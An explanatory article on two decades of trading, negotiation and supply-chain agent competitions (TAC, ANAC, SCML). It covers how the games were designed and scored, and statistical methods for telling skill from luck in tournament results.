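# What two decades of autonomous agent competitions teach about evaluating strategic AI

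## What were the trading, negotiation and supply-chain competitions?

Autonomous agent competitions are tournaments in which research groups enter computer programs, called agents, to trade or bargain against one another. The groups write their agents beforehand and cannot intervene once play starts. Most of the record since 2000 comes from the Trading Agent Competition (TAC), whose games simulated markets, and the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), in which agents haggle over the terms of a deal. ANAC later added a Supply Chain Management League (SCML), in which agents run factories.

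Researchers now put agents driven by large language models into similar games to test how well they compete and bargain. The organizers of the older tournaments had already faced many of the difficulties of scoring such play, and they documented many of them.

### The Trading Agent Competition

TAC grew out of a shortage of data. Around 2000, programs were starting to trade in online markets, but outsiders could learn little about how they did it. *The 2001 Trading Agent Competition* (Wellman, Greenwald and colleagues, 2002) observed that designers of successful agents kept their strategies secret to protect an advantage, and that designers of unsuccessful ones were also reluctant to discuss theirs. Researchers therefore studied their own agents playing against other agents they had built. Wellman's group thought conclusions from such work were fragile, because a strategy's success depends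 on the other strategies present, and a single designer had chosen them all. In a public tournament, modelled on the Santa Fe auction tournament of 1990, agents would face opponents built by other people.

Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan and Peter Wurman of North Carolina State University organised the first Trading Agent Competition, which held its final in Boston on 8 July 2000. Each agent acted as a travel agent for eight clients and had to assemble their trips by buying flights, hotel rooms and event tickets in 28 simultaneous auctions. It competed in those auctions against seven other agents buying for their own clients.

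In *Agents & Automated Online Trading*, O'Malley (2001), a programmer on the Michigan team, counts 18 entrants from six countries in the qualifying round of that first tournament, defining an entrant as the group or person behind an agent. In *The First International Trading Agent Competition*, Stone and Greenwald (2000), who both had agents in the final, count 22 competing agents. The counts probably differ because some groups entered more than one agent, as several did in the 2001 qualifying round, though neither account confirms this. Twelve agents advanced to Boston, and eight of them played in the final.

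The travel game ran until 2006. TAC added a supply-chain game (TAC SCM) in 2003, in which each agent ran a computer manufacturer that bought components, scheduled an assembly line and bid for customers' orders of finished PCs. In the market design game (CAT), added in 2007, agents ran competing exchanges and set the rules for other traders instead of trading themselves. In the ad auctions game of 2009, agents were advertisers bidding for keywords on a search engine. Power TAC, the last game introduced, simulates an electricity market. Its agents are brokers that buy power wholesale and sell it to households and businesses under tariffs they design, and customers can switch to a rival's tariff.

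Power TAC's starting date depends on what counts as a start. Ketter and Symeonidis (2012), in *Competitive Benchmarking*, list it as played from 2011 but put its official launch in 2012. The history on the Power TAC website begins with pilot trials in 2012 and gives the first final ranking for 2013.

By 2012 TAC had drawn more than 350 entries across all its games, according to Ketter and Symeonidis, though their article starts the count in 2000 in one place and in 2002 in another. Many teams returned year after year, so the number of separate groups was much smaller. Ketter and Symeonidis count a little over 30 teams that used TAC systematically to test their strategies. They also acknowledge that only teams with strong programming skills could take part, which discouraged economists among others, so the tournaments mainly sampled strategies devised by computer scientists.

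Power TAC last ran in December 2022. On 1 November it had four registrations. Collins (2022), in *Slight schedule change for 2022 tournament*, told entrants that the organisers would shorten both rounds and, if nobody else signed up, add an agent from an earlier year. Five brokers played in the finals. VidyutVanika, a joint entry by the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad (IIIT Hyderabad) and the company TCS, won for the second year running. IIIT Hyderabad (2022) reported in *VV22* that the Power TAC tournaments ended with this victory.

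### Negotiation contests, and a different supply-chain game

TAC's agents interacted mostly through auctions and requests for quotes. In ANAC's basic setting, two agents exchange offers on several issues, such as salary and the number of office days, without access to each other's preferences. Delft University of Technology and Bar-Ilan University organised the first edition in 2010, with seven teams from five universities. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, 2010–2015* (Baarslag, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2015) reports that five years later there were 24 teams from nine universities.

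ANAC has run every year since. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag et al., 2026) reports that 142 researchers in 42 teams took part in 2025. It compares this turnout with "7 participants" in 2010, but those seven were teams, so the contest grew from 7 teams to 42.

SCML, which joined ANAC in 2019, resembles TAC SCM in name and subject but little else. In TAC SCM every entrant assembled PCs and dealt with suppliers and customers programmed by the organisers, whereas in SCML the entrants' factories trade with one another. ANAC's *Supply Chain Management League* (2026) describes a game with no central market, in which agents negotiate purchases and sales privately in pairs. An agent typically has several negotiations open at once, and they depend on each other because a factory pays a penalty if it promises goods it cannot make.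 The only contracts agents do not control are at the two ends of the chain, where the simulation supplies raw materials and takes finished products.

SCML has two tracks. In OneShot, goods perish at the end of each simulated day, so a bad day does little lasting harm beyond its effect on how partners negotiate later. In Standard, goods can be kept but cost money to store, and delivery dates are also negotiated, so agents have to plan ahead.

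In 2026 ANAC had three leagues: SCML, the Automated Negotiation League (ANL) and the Human-Agent Negotiation league. ANL agents that year earned points partly for misleading their opponents. In the human league, an agent bargains with a person and can send text with its offers. This was the league's first full edition, after a 2025 pilot in which conference attendees conducted 1,456 negotiations against agents. According to ANAC (2026), the season involved 190 people and 78 qualified entries, with 32 in ANL, 19 in the human league and 27 in SCML (13 in OneShot and 14 in Standard). The year before, 17 teams had submitted to ANL and 20 had qualified in SCML, so the human league accounts for nearly half of the rise. The organisers plan a fourth league for 2027, in which an agent and a person negotiate as one team against a third party.

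### The yearly cycle

Ketter and Symeonidis describe the TAC year as a cycle. Groups build or update their agents and enter them in the competition, usually alongside a conference where they can discuss their work. Afterwards they publish the agents, so anyone can run experiments with the whole collection. Those experiments lead to papers, the organisers revise the simulation, and the groups start building again.

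ANAC works in much the same way. In its 2026 season, a team registers, writes its strategy into a template and uploads the result, which the server test-runs. Practice tournaments with a public leaderboard run through the season, and a team can keep replacing its agent until the deadline. It must also submit a short report or description of how the agent works. Two ANL teams lost their place in the official competition because they did not, including one that had reached 12th on a leaderboard of about forty.

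The requirement makes more sense because ANAC publishes the agents' code afterwards, as it has done since 2010. In 2025, the code and reports of all that year's SCML agents were available five days after the closing session, in a package that also holds the agents of earlier years (ANAC, 2025). TAC only encouraged teams to release their code, so Collins's stand-in for the missing Power TAC entrants had to come from among the published agents.

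Entrants can build directly on agents published in earlier rounds. SCML kept its game mechanics unchanged from 2024 to 2025, so entrants could work from the previous year's code and reports, as Aydoğan and colleagues note. More often, organisers changed the game between rounds. In 2011 ANAC introduced deals that lose value over time, and it added outside options in 2012 and negotiations among more than two parties in 2015. Power TAC rewrote its distribution charges in 2016 because the old ones gave brokers no reason to hold down peak demand.

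All this suits a research community that wants to learn from its own results, but it complicates measurement, because an agent that plays in two successive years may face different opponents under different rules. Rule changes are visible in the specification. The effect of the opponents is harder to see, and it would remain even if the rules never changed.

### Why a strategic evaluation has no answer key

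In a strategic evaluation, what an action earns depends on what the other players do, so there is no fixed list of right answers as there is for an arithmetic test. Before the first TAC, Wurman said in University of Michigan's *Lab sponsors competition for e-commerce robots* that the difficulty arises because the environment keeps changing with the actions of the other agents.

The hotel auctions in that first TAC show how much this can matter. A client couldn't travel without a room, so once an agent had paid for the flights, a room was worth about as much as the whole trip, roughly $1,000. All winners paid the lowest winning bid rather than their own. In the preliminary rounds, a few agents bid around $1,000, won every room they bid on, and paid far less. Stone and Greenwald report that most of the others noticed this and adopted the same strategy for the competition itself. High bids then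 often outnumbered rooms, prices rose sharply, and many agents finished games with negative scores.

The table below simplifies the episode to two agents with two strategies each. An agent can bid high, offering full value for any room, or hold back, avoiding the rooms likely to become expensive and accepting somewhat worse trips. The numbers are invented, and the first in each cell is agent A's.

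| | B bids high | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A bids high** | −1, −1 | 3, 0 |
| **A holds back** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

Each number is a payoff, which is an agent's profit or some other measure of how good the outcome is for it. Each cell corresponds to a strategy profile, which lists each player's strategy. "A bids high, B holds back" is one of the four profiles.

No strategy in the table is always best for A, because the better choice depends on what B does. If B holds back, A gets 3 by bidding high and only 2 by holding back. If B bids high, A loses 1 by bidding high too and would get 0 by holding back.

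Game theorists look instead for stable strategy profiles, called Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Both agents holding back gives the largest total but is not an equilibrium, because either could move from 2 to 3 by bidding high. Both bidding high is not an equilibrium either. The profile in which A bids high and B holds back is an equilibrium, because A would fall from 3 to 2 by switching, and B from 0 to −1. The same is true when B bids high and A holds back.

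There is a third equilibrium, in which the agents leave their choice to chance. A mixed strategy is a rule that picks among strategies with fixed probabilities. Suppose B bids high with probability *p*. Then A can expect

- −1 × *p* + 3 × (1 − *p*) = 3 − 4*p* from bidding high, and
- 0 × *p* + 2 × (1 − *p*) = 2 − 2*p* from holding back.

The two expected payoffs are equal when *p* is one half. If each agent bids high half the time, each expects a payoff of 1 whatever it does, so neither can gain by changing.

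The same calculation applies to a tournament if *p* is the share of high bidders in the field, meaning the agents that a given agent plays against. Bidding high earns more than holding back when fewer than half of the field bid high. Above half it earns less, and above three quarters it loses money. This is roughly what happened in 2000. The teams that copied the high bidders had read the evidence of the preliminary rounds correctly, but that evidence no longer applied once they all acted on it.

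Finding an equilibrium isn't enough to determine the best strategy. Even this small game has three equilibria, and each works only if the other player also follows it. Against opponents who all hold back, the half-and-half mixture earns 2.5 points per game, while always bidding high earns 3. Against opponents who all bid high, the mixture loses half a point per game, while holding back loses nothing. An entrant who wants to win therefore has to guess how the other entrants will bid.

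A tournament score therefore reflects both the agent and the field it competed against. The TAC organisers acknowledged this in *Trading Agents Competing* (Wellman, Cheng and colleagues, 2003), which looked for progress over the first three tournaments. They granted that judging an agent against a different field is not strictly fair, since the other agents are part of the environment, but thought it could still be instructive.

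## How were the games designed and scored?

A score also depends on the rules, and agents face different problems in the three main games. In TAC's travel game, the main problem is buying goods that are worthless on their own. In ANAC's basic game, it is bargaining with a single opponent. SCML combines both problems.

### Eight travel agents and 28 auctions

The travel agents' clients wanted to fly from the fictional TACtown to the city hosting the tournament and back within the same five-day period. A game lasted 15 minutes in 2000 and 12 minutes in 2001. The 28 auctions followed three sets of rules.

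| Goods | Auctions | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 8 (arrivals on days 1–4, departures on days 2–5) | The organisers' seller offers unlimited tickets at a price that moves at random. An agent that meets the price gets its ticket immediately. |
| Hotel rooms | 8 (two hotels, four nights) | Each hotel has 16 rooms a night. The 16 highest bids win, and all pay the sixteenth-highest. |
| Event tickets | 12 (three kinds of event, four days) | Each agent starts with some tickets, and agents buy and sell among themselves throughout the game. |

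*ATTac-2000* (Stone, Littman and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the hotel rule with 15 bids of $300 and two of $150. All 16 rooms sell for $150, and the earlier of the two low bids gets the last one. Agents could not resell rooms or flights, so an agent that changed its plan wasted whatever it had already bought.

Clients' preferences varied at random. Each client had ideal travel dates, a premium of $50 to $150 for staying in the better hotel, and a value of up to $200 for each kind of event. A trip counted only if it had flights both ways and a room in the same hotel for every night in between. For a complete trip, the client's utility function (a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is) was

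utility = 1000 − travel penalty + hotel bonus + fun bonus

The travel penalty was $100 for each day between the client's actual and ideal arrival dates, plus $100 for each day between the actual and ideal departure dates. The hotel bonus was the client's premium for the better hotel, added only if the client stayed there. The fun bonus was the total value of the events the client attended. A client could attend at most one event a night and each type of event only once.

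Stone and Littman's group list the preferences of the clients that their agent ATTac-2000, which won the first tournament, served in one game of the final. One client wanted to arrive on day 1 and leave on day 3, and valued the better hotel at an extra $125, the symphony at $124, and baseball at $113. The agent booked this client one night in the better hotel and a baseball game, with a flight home on day 2. The trip was worth 1000, minus 100 for leaving a day early, plus 125 for the hotel and 113 for baseball, for a total of 1138.

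Both compromises make sense given the other goods. Leaving early lowered the client's utility by $100 but saved the price of a second night's room. If air fares were equal and the agent had no event ticket for that night, cutting the stay short was right whenever the room would have cost more than $100. Another client staying the same night valued the symphony at $135 and baseball at only $12, so the agent earned more in total by giving that client the symphony ticket. A third client wanted to arrive on day 4 but came on day 3, because the extra night left time to use a theatre ticket worth $177. Five of the eight clients travelled on dates other than the ones they wanted.

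The eight trips had a combined utility of 9,443. An agent's score was this total minus what it spent, plus what it earned from selling tickets. Spending evidently offset a large share of the utility, since the winner of the 2001 final averaged only 3,670 points a game, according to Wellman and colleagues.

In 2000 an agent also had to work out which client should get which goods, and only two entrants found the best allocation in every game of the final. By 2001 the entrants understood this problem well, and the organisers had the server solve it for everyone. Differences in score then depended more on trading and less on allocation.

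### Bargaining with a stranger

ANAC's agents follow the alternating offers protocol. One agent makes an offer, and the other can accept it, walk away, or make a counteroffer, which cancels the first offer. They take turns until they agree, one of them walks away, or time runs out.

Each offer must specify a value for every issue. Both agents know the issues and their possible values, but each agent has a private utility function. In the early contests, this function gave every complete deal a number between 0 and 1. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) describes the 2011 contest's functions as weighted sums, with a weight for each issue and a number for each possible value.

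Consider an example, with invented numbers, in which an applicant and an employer negotiate over salary and office days. The applicant gives salary a weight of 0.7 and office days 0.3, while the employer gives salary 0.2 and office days 0.8.

| Deal | Applicant | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Middle salary, two office days | 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72 | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.10 |
| High salary, five office days | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 |

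The choice of deal matters a lot to the employer but hardly at all to the applicant. If the applicant knew this, it could give up 0.02 and propose a deal that the employer would gladly accept. But it sees only the employer's offers. Many agents therefore use the offers they receive to build an opponent model, an estimate of what the opponent wants or will do.

Two rules created time pressure. In 2011 the two agents shared three minutes of real time, so an agent that took longer to calculate left time for fewer offers, and neither could know how many rounds there would be. In 2010 each agent had had its own three minutes and needed to track its opponent's clock as well. In four of the eight scenarios of the 2011 final, deals also lost value over time. A deal with utility *U* was worth *U* × *d*^*t*, where *d* was a discount factor between 0 and 1 and *t* was the share of the time already gone.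 In a scenario about buying a laptop, *d* was 0.424, so a deal worth 0.72 at the start would have been worth about 0.47 halfway through and 0.31 at the deadline.

In 2011, an agent that reached no agreement scored zero, so almost any deal was better than none. ANAC changed this in 2012 by giving each agent a private reservation value, which is what a negotiator gets if the talks fail. An agent with a reservation value of 0.5 should turn down a deal worth 0.4, and its opponent has to guess what that value is.

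The organisers ran the contest as a round robin. In the 2011 qualifying round, each of 18 agents met each of the 17 others in 18 scenarios, and each pair played every scenario twice so that both agents could take both sides. That gives

18 × 17 ÷ 2 × 2 × 18 = 5,508 negotiations,

and the organisers ran the whole set three times, for a total of 16,524. At three minutes each, these would have taken up to 34 days on one computer running them one after another. The organisers used five. The eight best agents went on to a final with new scenarios.

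An agent's score was the average utility it obtained for itself. An opponent's gain from a deal did not directly lower that score, though a generous deal did raise a rival's average. Later contests sometimes measured the joint result too. *The Sixth Automated Negotiating Agents Competition ANAC 2015* reports that the organisers picked the 2015 finalists by individual utility and by the Nash product, which is the parties' utilities multiplied together. Aydoğan and colleagues report that the 2025 negotiation league used individual utility and Nash distance, which is how far a deal falls from the one with the highest Nash product.

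### Factories that negotiate every trade

ANAC's basic game gives each agent a utility function. In *Supply Chain Management World*, Mohammad, Areyan Viqueira and colleagues (2019) designed the game behind SCML because businesses are rarely given one. What a company should accept from one supplier depends on what another is offering, and both change during negotiations. Agents in the original SCML game therefore had to work out what each contract was worth to them.

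The OneShot track is the simplest version. *Supply Chain Management League (OneShot)* (Mohammed, Greenwald and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain with two layers of factories. First-layer factories receive contracts to buy raw material, turn it into an intermediate product and sell that to the second layer. Second-layer factories finish the product and receive contracts to sell it. Agents cannot change these contracts. They negotiate only the quantity and price of the intermediate product, which is delivered the same day.

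A simulation might last 100 days, with about 20 rounds of offers a day. At the start of each day, the simulation assigns new outer contracts and sets new costs for surplus and missing goods. The agents then negotiate, and the simulation carries out the contracts and publishes updated average prices.

Suppose a second-layer factory has to deliver 10 finished units today at $20 each. It pays $12 for each part and $2 to process it. Each unit it fails to deliver costs a $5 penalty, and each surplus part costs $1 to throw away. (These figures are invented too, and the real penalties depend on market prices.)

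| Parts bought | Price per part | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $12 | 200 − 120 − 20 = $60 |
| 10 | $13 | 200 − 130 − 20 = $50 |
| 8 | $12 | 160 − 96 − 16 − 10 = $38 |
| 12 | $12 | 200 − 144 − 20 − 2 = $34 |

Being off by two units in quantity costs the factory more here than paying the higher price for every part. The right quantity is hard to get because the factory negotiates with several suppliers at once. If it needs 10 parts and asks four suppliers for 10 each, it ends up with 40 when they all accept. Asking each for two or three leaves it short if one refuses.

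The organisers made quantity this important on purpose. In OneShot, an agent can propose only two prices, one unit apart. The organisers cut the range to two values in 2023 and told entrants to focus more on matching supply with demand and less on buying low and selling high (SCML, 2023).

Besides differing in storage and delivery dates, the Standard track lets factories buy larger quantities and agree on prices in a wider range, for example 10 per cent either side of the recent average (Mohammed, Greenwald and colleagues, 2024, *Supply Chain Management League (Standard)*). The supply chain can also have more layers, in which case a factory in the middle bargains with its suppliers and customers at the same time. Its profit on a given day understates how well it is doing, because stock in the warehouse doesn't count towards profit until the factory sells it.

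Broken contracts used to have more complicated consequences. *Supply Chain Management League 2021* (Mohammed, Areyan Viqueira and colleagues, 2023) describes rules under which a seller without enough goods had to buy the rest on a spot market at more than the usual price. A buyer without enough money went bankrupt, and the simulation closed its factory and sold off its assets. A public list showed which agents had broken contracts. In 2024 the organisers replaced all this with a penalty for shortfalls, mainly to make agents easier to program.

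Profit is the score in both tracks. In 2021 the organisers measured it relative to a factory's starting money:

profit = (final balance + ½ × value of leftover stock − starting balance) ÷ starting balance

The organisers counted stock at half its market value so that agents would sell it. A factory that began with $1,000 and ended with $1,150 in cash and $200 worth of stock would score (1,150 + 100 − 1,000) ÷ 1,000 = 0.25. TAC's supply-chain game counted leftover stock as worthless.

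The 2019 league ranked agents by their average score across simulations, which a few extreme results can distort. The current rules use a truncated mean, which drops some of an agent's highest and lowest scores before averaging the rest. Each simulation includes at most one copy of an agent, except in a former track where copies could collude.

### Keeping the outcome open

An entrant who knew in advance what would happen in a game could write a script for it. In the University of Michigan's announcement of the first TAC, Wurman said the organisers had meant the game to be difficult to predict. They drew clients and starting tickets at random for every game, and SCML's organisers do the same with contracts and costs. TAC's designers also wanted a game that was easy to enter but too complicated to solve with game theory alone. In *Decision-Theoretic Bidding Based on Learned Density Models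 in Simultaneous, Interacting Auctions*, Stone, Schapire and colleagues (2011) say they did not try to compute an equilibrium for their 2001 agent because the calculation was out of reach and they doubted that their opponents would play equilibrium strategies. They preferred to tune the agent to how the others had behaved in earlier rounds.

In the 2001 preliminary rounds, a typical agent played about 270 qualifying games and then about 315 seeding games, which determined its place in the semifinals. Later games counted for more, which encouraged teams to experiment early and settle on a stable agent by the end. Stone and Schapire's team used records of these games to train a program that predicted how much further each hotel price would rise, given the minutes left and the prices so far. Entrants did not know their opponents during the seeding games. They did for the semifinals and final,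 and the team added the opponents' identities to the program's inputs.

Such data can go out of date quickly. The agent livingagents, which won in 2001, relied on average hotel prices from the preliminary rounds, but prices in the final were much lower. Wellman and colleagues suspect that the finalists were better at keeping prices down. The error doesn't seem to have hurt livingagents.

TAC's supply-chain game made more information public. Its server recorded every request, bid and production decision and released the log after each game. In *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues used these logs to document how rivals of their agent, Deep Maize, made their opening purchases. SCML's agents have much less information during play, because only the two parties to a negotiation see its offers.

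ANAC's organisers were stricter about memory. In 2011 they started a fresh copy of each agent for every negotiation and did not let agents store data or use the internet, because they wanted agents that could deal with unknown opponents. SCML has a similar rule, although an agent can learn about its partners from day to day within one simulation. ANAC's teams could still learn between rounds, as the organisers gave the eight finalists of 2011 the full qualifying results and two weeks to improve their agents.

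Organisers who wrote all the scenarios themselves might unintentionally favour some kinds of agent, so ANAC asked the entrants to supply them. The scenarios in the 2011 final ranged from 3 possible deals to 390,625. Because each team knew its own scenario, the rules prohibited agents from recognising particular ones. The finalists also submitted new scenarios so that no team could benefit from having tuned its agent to the old ones. The final was therefore a held-out test, meaning that entrants could not see the scenarios, other than their own, while building their agents.

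Besides the changes of 2011, 2012 and 2015, ANAC introduced new challenges in 2013 and 2014. In 2013, the challenge was to learn across scenarios. In 2014, it was to negotiate over very large sets of possible deals in which the value of one issue could depend on the others. Changing the challenge each year kept the previous year's winner from simply winning again.

Because of the time limits, a good score in the travel game partly reflected careful engineering. Each round of calculating and bidding took ATTac-2000 from ten seconds to well over a minute, depending mainly on how busy the server was. Its designers had it start its final purchases early enough for two rounds, although it needed only one, because missing the end of the game would have been disastrous.

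### Interesting or realistic

Wellman and colleagues admit that making the travel game interesting and challenging sometimes conflicted with keeping it realistic. Their example is the 2001 hotel auctions, which closed one at a time in random order to make agents bid early, although real hotels do not sell rooms that way. Stone and Schapire's team point to a larger departure from reality. A TAC agent is given exact information about what each client wants and how much it is worth to them, whereas a real travel agent would have to ask, and the clients might not know themselves.

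They also defend the simplification because a clear-cut objective let entrants work on bidding and strategy without first settling whether their model of the market was right, which takes up much of the effort in real applications. Although the auctions were somewhat contrived, each was of a type in real use.

SCML's designers made similar cuts. Their full design had transport companies, banks and limited warehouses, but in the 2019 league transport was free and instant, storage was unlimited, and nobody needed a loan because the starting money was sufficient. They wanted newcomers to be able to enter and entrants to focus on negotiation. They also worried that trade might stop altogether, so they tuned the game to prevent this and supplied a simple baseline agent that was eager to trade. This kept the market going, but a factory's profit then presumably depended partly on how well it dealt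 with an unusually willing partner.

Baarslag's group criticised earlier research for assuming that negotiators know something of each other's preferences and that talks last a fixed number of rounds. Their contest, ANAC, dropped both assumptions for the sake of realism, but its agents could only exchange offers, with no way to explain or ask for anything.

Wellman and colleagues thought that any such abstraction risked rewarding behaviour that real markets would not. The component pricing rule in TAC's supply-chain game later became a clear example.

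### Why open the game to strangers

If a researcher's new bidding strategy beats five others that the same researcher wrote, it may be good, or the other five may share a weakness that the researcher never noticed. Running more games won't show which is true, because the same weakness would be present in every game. Wellman's group called such results fragile for this reason.

Negotiation research had a similar problem. According to Baarslag and colleagues, many researchers tested their strategies only against fairly simple opponents and used their own set-ups, which made results hard to compare. Mohammad and colleagues add that having separate teams compete in a common environment is closer to real negotiation, where the parties have not agreed on their methods beforehand.

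Estelle and colleagues give four advantages of studying strategy in a competition, drawn from their experience with Deep Maize:

- Somebody else designs the game, so investigators cannot shape it to suit their own ideas. The authors joke that this kind of bias often dooms research projects "to success".
- The investigators do not control who enters, and may therefore meet behaviour that they had not anticipated, from single agents or from the field as a whole.
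- The game can be complex. Theorists often have to simplify a model until they can solve it, and the simplification may decide the answer.
- The software specifies the game exactly, so investigators can run it again under controlled conditions.

Researchers can watch trading on a real exchange, but they cannot replay the day with one trader's strategy changed.

Entrants can surprise each other more when they work independently, and open code reduces that independence. Borrowing from published agents probably makes entries stronger but also more similar than their separate authorship suggests.

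Estelle and colleagues concede that it is hard to justify conclusions beyond the particular environment studied. Open entry doesn't help, because every team plays the same game. In OneShot, for example, agents can move the price by only one unit, so winning is weak evidence that an agent negotiates prices well.

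## How do you tell skill from luck in a tournament?

After 23 of the 24 games in the 2001 travel game final, livingagents led ATTac, the entry of Stone and Schapire's team, by an average of 22 points a game. ATTac could still have won the final by beating livingagents by 514 points in the last game, a margin that Wellman and colleagues describe as well within the normal range for a single game. Instead, livingagents won that game 4,626 to 3,979 and finished with an average of 3,670 to ATTac's 3,622.

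### Correcting for the clients

Clients were drawn at random, and some were easier to serve profitably than others, so an agent could get lucky. That luck evens out over hundreds of games, but it may not over 24. Wellman's group therefore estimated how much each finalist had gained or lost from its clients.

They used a linear regression on the games of the seeding round. After a little trial and error they settled on three features of an agent's set of clients: the total number of days the clients wanted to travel, the total value they placed on entertainment, and the ratio of "easy" days (1 and 4) to "hard" days (2 and 3) in the trips they wanted. The model had the form

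score = agent's own level + *b*₁ × travel days + *b*₂ × entertainment value + *b*₃ × easy-to-hard ratio + unexplained remainder

Giving each agent its own level keeps the regression from attributing the agent's skill to its clients. The group could then use the three estimated coefficients to calculate how favourable each finalist's clients had been and adjust that finalist's average accordingly.

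| Agent | Average in the final | Adjustment | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| livingagents | 3670 | −66 | 3604 |
| ATTac | 3622 | +42 | 3664 |
| whitebear | 3513 | −72 | 3441 |
| Urlaub01 | 3421 | −2 | 3419 |
| Retsina | 3352 | −30 | 3322 |
| SouthamptonTAC | 3254 | −64 | 3190 |
| CaiserSose | 3074 | +202 | 3276 |
| TacsMan | 2859 | −11 | 2848 |

The adjustment puts ATTac first, 60 points ahead of livingagents. CaiserSose had by far the least favourable clients and moves up one place.

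This doesn't show that ATTac was the better agent. The regression leaves out other kinds of luck, such as changes in air fares and the order in which the hotel auctions closed, and 60 points is a small lead in such a noisy game.

### How many games would be enough?

*A Statistical Analysis of the Trading Agent Competition 2001*, by Lanzi and Strada, who entered their own agent, polimi_bot, provides data for a rough estimate of the noise. Its seeding-round data imply that an agent's score varies from game to game with a standard deviation of about 1,140 points. Averaging over *n* games reduces the noise by a factor of √*n*, so the standard error of a 24-game average is about 1,140 ÷ √24 ≈ 230 points. If two agents' scores are independent, the standard error of the difference between their averages is about 330 points, much larger than the 48-point gap between livingagents and ATTac.

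On the same assumptions, it would take about 4,500 games for a 48-point gap to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. At 12 minutes each, those games would take more than five weeks of continuous play. The finalists were better than the seeding field and met in the same games, so the number of games needed may be quite different, but 24 is clearly too few.

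Lanzi and Strada left the semifinals and final out of their main analysis for this reason and tested the two earlier rounds, which had about 1,750 games in total. They found that the agents clearly differed overall, then compared them pair by pair. On the most cautious of their tests, the top 17 of 28 agents in the qualifying round performed about equally well, as did the top 13 of 19 in the seeding round. Less cautious tests split these into smaller groups, but the groups overlapped. In the seeding round, for example, the cautious test could separate SouthamptonTAC in first place from Retsina in eleventh, but it could not separate either of them from whitebear in second. Only the least cautious test put one agent alone at the top, SouthamptonTAC in the qualifying round, and that agent finished sixth in the final.

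The data were not ideal, because teams could change their agents during both rounds, so a single name may cover several versions, and because the scores did not meet the usual assumptions of the tests. Still, the organisers had reached a similar view. Wellman told the entrants that the organisers would not declare a winner and that observers could draw their own conclusions from the scores, although livingagents is usually remembered as the winner.

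### One bad game

SouthamptonTAC finished sixth largely because of one game, in which it crashed and lost more than 3,000 points. Without that game, its average would have been 3,531 instead of 3,254, enough for third place before any adjustment for clients.

Whether a crash should count against an agent depends on what the tournament is meant to measure. Someone choosing a program to trade real money would want to know that it crashes, while a researcher comparing bidding strategies might not care. Lanzi and Strada took the researcher's view and dropped each agent's ten worst scores, reasoning that these probably came from bugs.

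Even if crashes should count, 24 games are too few to count them fairly. If an agent like SouthamptonTAC crashes once in every hundred games, crashes lower its long-run average score by about 66 points. In a 24-game final, it has about a one in five chance of crashing at least once, and a single crash would lower its average by 277 points.

Some large losses aren't the agent's fault. In the second semifinal of the 2003 supply-chain tournament, an agent called HarTAC had connection problems in one game and lost $364 million. Estelle and colleagues calculate that leaving out this game would have changed its average from a loss of $32.95 million to a profit of $8.46 million. SCML's truncated mean protects against such accidents, but it also hides some failures that a user would want to know about.

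### Adjusting for demand

Each game in TAC's supply-chain competition took about an hour, and each semifinal heat had only nine games. The largest source of luck was customer demand. The server drew a starting level of between 80 and 320 requests a day and then let it drift, so some games had plenty of customers throughout and others had very few. Demand was the same for all six manufacturers in a game, but it differed for agents that played in different games.

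Estelle's group dealt with this by calculating a demand-adjusted profit. They first estimated how profit depends on demand by fitting a straight line to the games they had. They then averaged that line over all the levels of demand the server could produce, weighted by how likely each level was:

demand-adjusted profit = ∫ E[profit | *D*] × *p*(*D*) d*D*

Here *D* is a game's average number of customer requests per day, E[profit | *D*] is the expected profit at that level of demand, and *p*(*D*) is the probability density of *D*. The rules specified how demand evolves, so the group could estimate *p*(*D*) by simulating demand without playing any games. They ran 200,000 simulations. Playing that many full games would have taken 22.8 years. *D* had a mean of 196 and a standard deviation of 77.4, and many games fell near the extremes.

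Suppose the fitted line for some strategy, in millions of dollars, is

profit = −30 + 0.15 × *D*

and the games in the sample happened to have a mean demand of 240. The strategy's average profit in the sample is −30 + 0.15 × 240 = 6. With a straight line, the integral reduces to the value of the line at the true mean, which is −30 + 0.15 × 196 = −0.6. A strategy that appeared to earn $6 million a game would lose money in the long run. A sample like this wouldn't be very strange either, because the mean demand of nine games has a standard error of 77.4 ÷ √9 ≈ 26.

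If the true relationship is curved, the straight line introduces some bias. Estelle and colleagues accept this because, with so few games, the adjustment removes more error than it adds. The line is also specific to one set of opponents, so a researcher has to refit it when the field changes. Estelle's group used the method to compare games with and without one of Deep Maize's tactics.

### Replaying the same luck

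Organisers or researchers who control the server can give two agents the same luck instead of correcting for it afterwards. In *Efficient Statistical Methods for Evaluating Trading Agent Performance*, Sodomka, Collins and Gini (2007) modified the supply-chain server so that it could repeat any of its 37 random processes from one game to the next. A researcher could then run the old and new versions of an agent in the same 40 markets and compare them market by market.

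Suppose the old version earns 12, 3 and −4 (in $ million) in three markets and the new version earns 13, 4.5 and −3. Each version's profits vary so widely across markets that the difference between their averages, 3.7 and 4.8, could be luck. But the new version is ahead by 1, 1.5 and 1, and this lead varies much less than the profits do.

To find out how much noise this removes, the researchers had the same six agents play 20 games in each of five fixed markets. In ordinary games with random markets, the standard deviation of profit ranged from $3.5 million to $6.6 million across the six agents. In a fixed market it was about $1 million, which came from the agents' own random choices. For TacTex, the strongest of the six, market conditions accounted for about 97 per cent of the variance in its profit.

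They also compared the 2005 and 2006 versions of TacTex by all three methods. Replaying markets gave the least noisy result, but demand adjustment came close. This is encouraging for anyone who has only a tournament's records and cannot rerun it.

Replaying works only if nothing except the random numbers varies between runs. Gini explains in *To compete or not compete* that the supply-chain server met this condition because it sent its messages on a strict 15-second schedule. Her group had not managed to build a similar server for a simulated disaster-rescue competition.

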